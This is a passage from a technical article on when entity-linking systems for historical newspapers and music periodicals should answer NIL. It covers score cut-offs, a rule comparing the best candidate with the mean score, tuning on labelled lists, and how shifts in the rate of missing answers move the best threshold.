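of all lists. Li chose 9.4% on a test set where 6.1% of answers were missing, so that the model wrongly rejected 5% of the other lists. On a set of unfamiliar websites, where only 4.3% were missing and the tasks were harder, the false-abstention rate rose to 9.1%. The mismatch could be much worse between newspapers. A share of 20% might suit HIPE-2020 French, but on NewsEye German, where 48.5% of names are NIL, it would catch at most 41% of them even with a perfect ranking.

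Li also raised the share of missing-answer cases in the training data from 5.3% to 24.7%. After correcting for the cut-off, this improved accuracy by only about half a point more than the same amount of extra training with the original share. Adjusting the cut-off takes less work than changing the training data, so it makes sense to try it first.

### Comparing the best candidate with the rest

The general level of the scores can also vary from one name to the next. Graciotti and colleagues therefore tested rules that compare the best candidate with the others on its list. In their system for music periodicals, a search model scores each candidate. The system first removes candidates of the wrong type, such as a town when the text mentions a person, and those that date from after the periodical. With *s* as the best remaining score and *m* as the mean of the scores, it answers NIL if

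(s − m) / ((s + m)/2) < 0.023

Suppose three candidates score 80, 79 and 78. The best is 1 point above the mean of 79, which gives 0.013, so the system answers NIL. If they score 84, 79 and 77, the result is 4/82, or 0.049, and the system links the name to the first candidate.

The rule raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.74 on the periodicals and from 0.34 to 0.67 on the English newspapers of HIPE-2020. A fixed cut-off on the same scores reached 0.49 and 0.54. Using the median instead of the mean worked equally well. However, when a second model rescored the candidates, a fixed cut-off reached 0.72 on the periodicals and the mean rule 0.59. The best rule therefore depends on how the model produces its scores.

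If only one candidate is left, its score equals the mean, so the mean rule also makes the system answer NIL however good the match is. Short lists therefore need a separate rule.

The most common error on the periodicals was false abstention, in which the system answered NIL although the right entry was listed. This made up 38% of errors, or about 10 names in every 100. Forced choices affected about 6 names in 100. In another 31% of the errors, the system answered NIL because the search had missed the entry. Those abstentions are correct by the standard used here, and counting them that way would raise the share of right outcomes from about 74% to 82%.

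### Choosing the cut-off on labelled data

To choose a cut-off, a developer runs the system without abstention on labelled lists and records a score for how likely each list is to be missing the answer. The developer then sorts the lists by score and tries each possible cut-off, above which the system would abstain. A higher cut-off prevents fewer forced choices but also loses fewer right picks. If both errors are equally bad, the best cut-off is the one that maximizes the number of forced choices prevented minus the number of right picks lost. Otherwise, the developer can weight the two numbers by how bad each error is.

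In the following invented example, 300 of 1,000 lists lack the right answer. The last column shows the net gain if only 50 lacked it and the scores for each kind of list stayed the same.

| Abstain if "none" scores above | Forced choices prevented | Right picks lost | Net gain, 30% missing | Net gain, 5% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 5 | +85 | +8 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 20 | +130 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 55 | +135 | −43 |
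| 0.3 | 215 | 130 | +85 | −141 |

The best of these cut-offs is 0.5 when 30% of answers are missing but 0.9 when 5% are. Accurate probabilities would have to change in the same way. Suppose a list from the first collection has a 90% chance of lacking the answer, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the second collection, the odds for an otherwise identical list are

9 × (0.05/0.95) / (0.30/0.70) = 1.1

That is a probability of only about 52%. A stated scoring rule can set the confidence a model should require, but the model can apply the rule correctly only if its confidence reflects the collection in use.

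The developer should choose the cut-off on one set of lists and measure the result on another, because the best of many cut-offs will look too good on the data used to choose it. Graciotti and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and do not mention a separate set for tuning, so their 0.74 may be slightly too high. They also trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise NIL from HIPE-2020 newspapers only, and it too reached 0.74 on the periodicals, which is some reassurance.

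A few hundred labelled lists can be enough to set a useful threshold. Zhou and colleagues used 500 to set thresholds for two older selectors that had no "none" option. One of them, BLINK, rose from 65.4 to 72.5 F1, about as large a gain as GenDecider got from its "None" option. GenDecider still scored higher, but it was the better selector even without "None". The best threshold was 0.9 for BLINK and 0.1 for the other selector, so a threshold can't just be copied from one model to another.

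Small samples give imprecise estimates of recall when missing answers are rare. If 5% of lists lack the right answer, 500 lists contain only about 25 such cases, and a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. A removal test can supply more cases, provided the developer corrects for the real rate of missing answers.

### Which remedy suits which project

A cut-off suits a project with a few hundred labelled lists, access to the model's scores and a fairly steady missing-answer rate. A library that processes one newspaper over a few decades might meet all three conditions. If it processed several newspapers with different rates, it would need a labelled sample from each. Abstaining on a fixed share of lists is useful when the model changes often but the texts do not.

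Some commercial models return only text. A developer could then ask the same question several times and use the share of "none" replies as a score, though this requires more calls. In a system with a separate search model, as in the music periodicals, the search scores may be available even if the language model's are not.

Training makes more sense when the developer has thousands of labelled names, an open model and a large collection to process. It can improve the ranking, whereas a cut-off can only trade one kind of error for another. The training lists should come from the same search that the finished system will use, including its failures, and the share of lists without the right answer should be close to the share in real use. Training can shift the scores overall, so the developer has to set any cut-off again afterwards.
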